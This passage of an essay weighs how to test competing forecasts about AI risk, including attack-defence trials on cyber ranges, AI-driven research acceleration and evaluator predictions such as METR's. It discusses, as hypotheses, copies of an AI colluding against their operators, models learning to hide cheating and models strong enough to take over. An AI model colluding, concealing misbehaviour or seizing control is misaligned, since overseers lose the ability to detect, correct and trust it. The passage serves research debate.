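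Defence is easier to test. Evaluators could run the same attack on a cyber range with and without active defenders who also have AI. If stronger models lost more of their advantage against such defenders, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor. If they succeeded about as often in both cases, access controls would look like temporary protection. Evidence that separate copies of an AI keep cooperating against their operators, even when they could do better by reporting one another, would most strengthen Karnofsky's argument. Evidence that they reliably report one another would most weaken it.

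The next year or two of research will help test the views of AI 2027, Greenblatt and Erdil. If progress keeps accelerating while computing power grows at its old rate, Erdil's emphasis on experiments will be hard to defend. If progress stays at about twice its old rate even as AI does more and more of the work, the feedback is probably too weak for the fast scenarios.

Weaker models already show warning signs, but people interpret them differently. Greenblatt expected misbehaviour to become rarer with each new model while the worst cases became more serious. Less frequent misbehaviour only partly reassures him, because punishing the cheating that developers catch may also teach models to hide it. Patel objected that this view seems impossible to disprove, since good results would count as a bad sign. Greenblatt replied that worse results would worry him more, and that some recent incidents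 had been worse than he expected. As a fairer test, developers could predict how a new model will misbehave and how often, and outsiders could check the predictions. A run of accurate predictions would be evidence that lessons from one generation of models carry over to the next.

Yudkowsky and Soares would probably still not accept that record as proof that the next generation is safe, because every model in it would have been too weak to take over. They would need a way to understand a system's goals that does not depend on watching how it behaves. Evaluators such as METR make a more modest claim, that a model will stay below a dangerous level for a few months. Even this can be hard to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.
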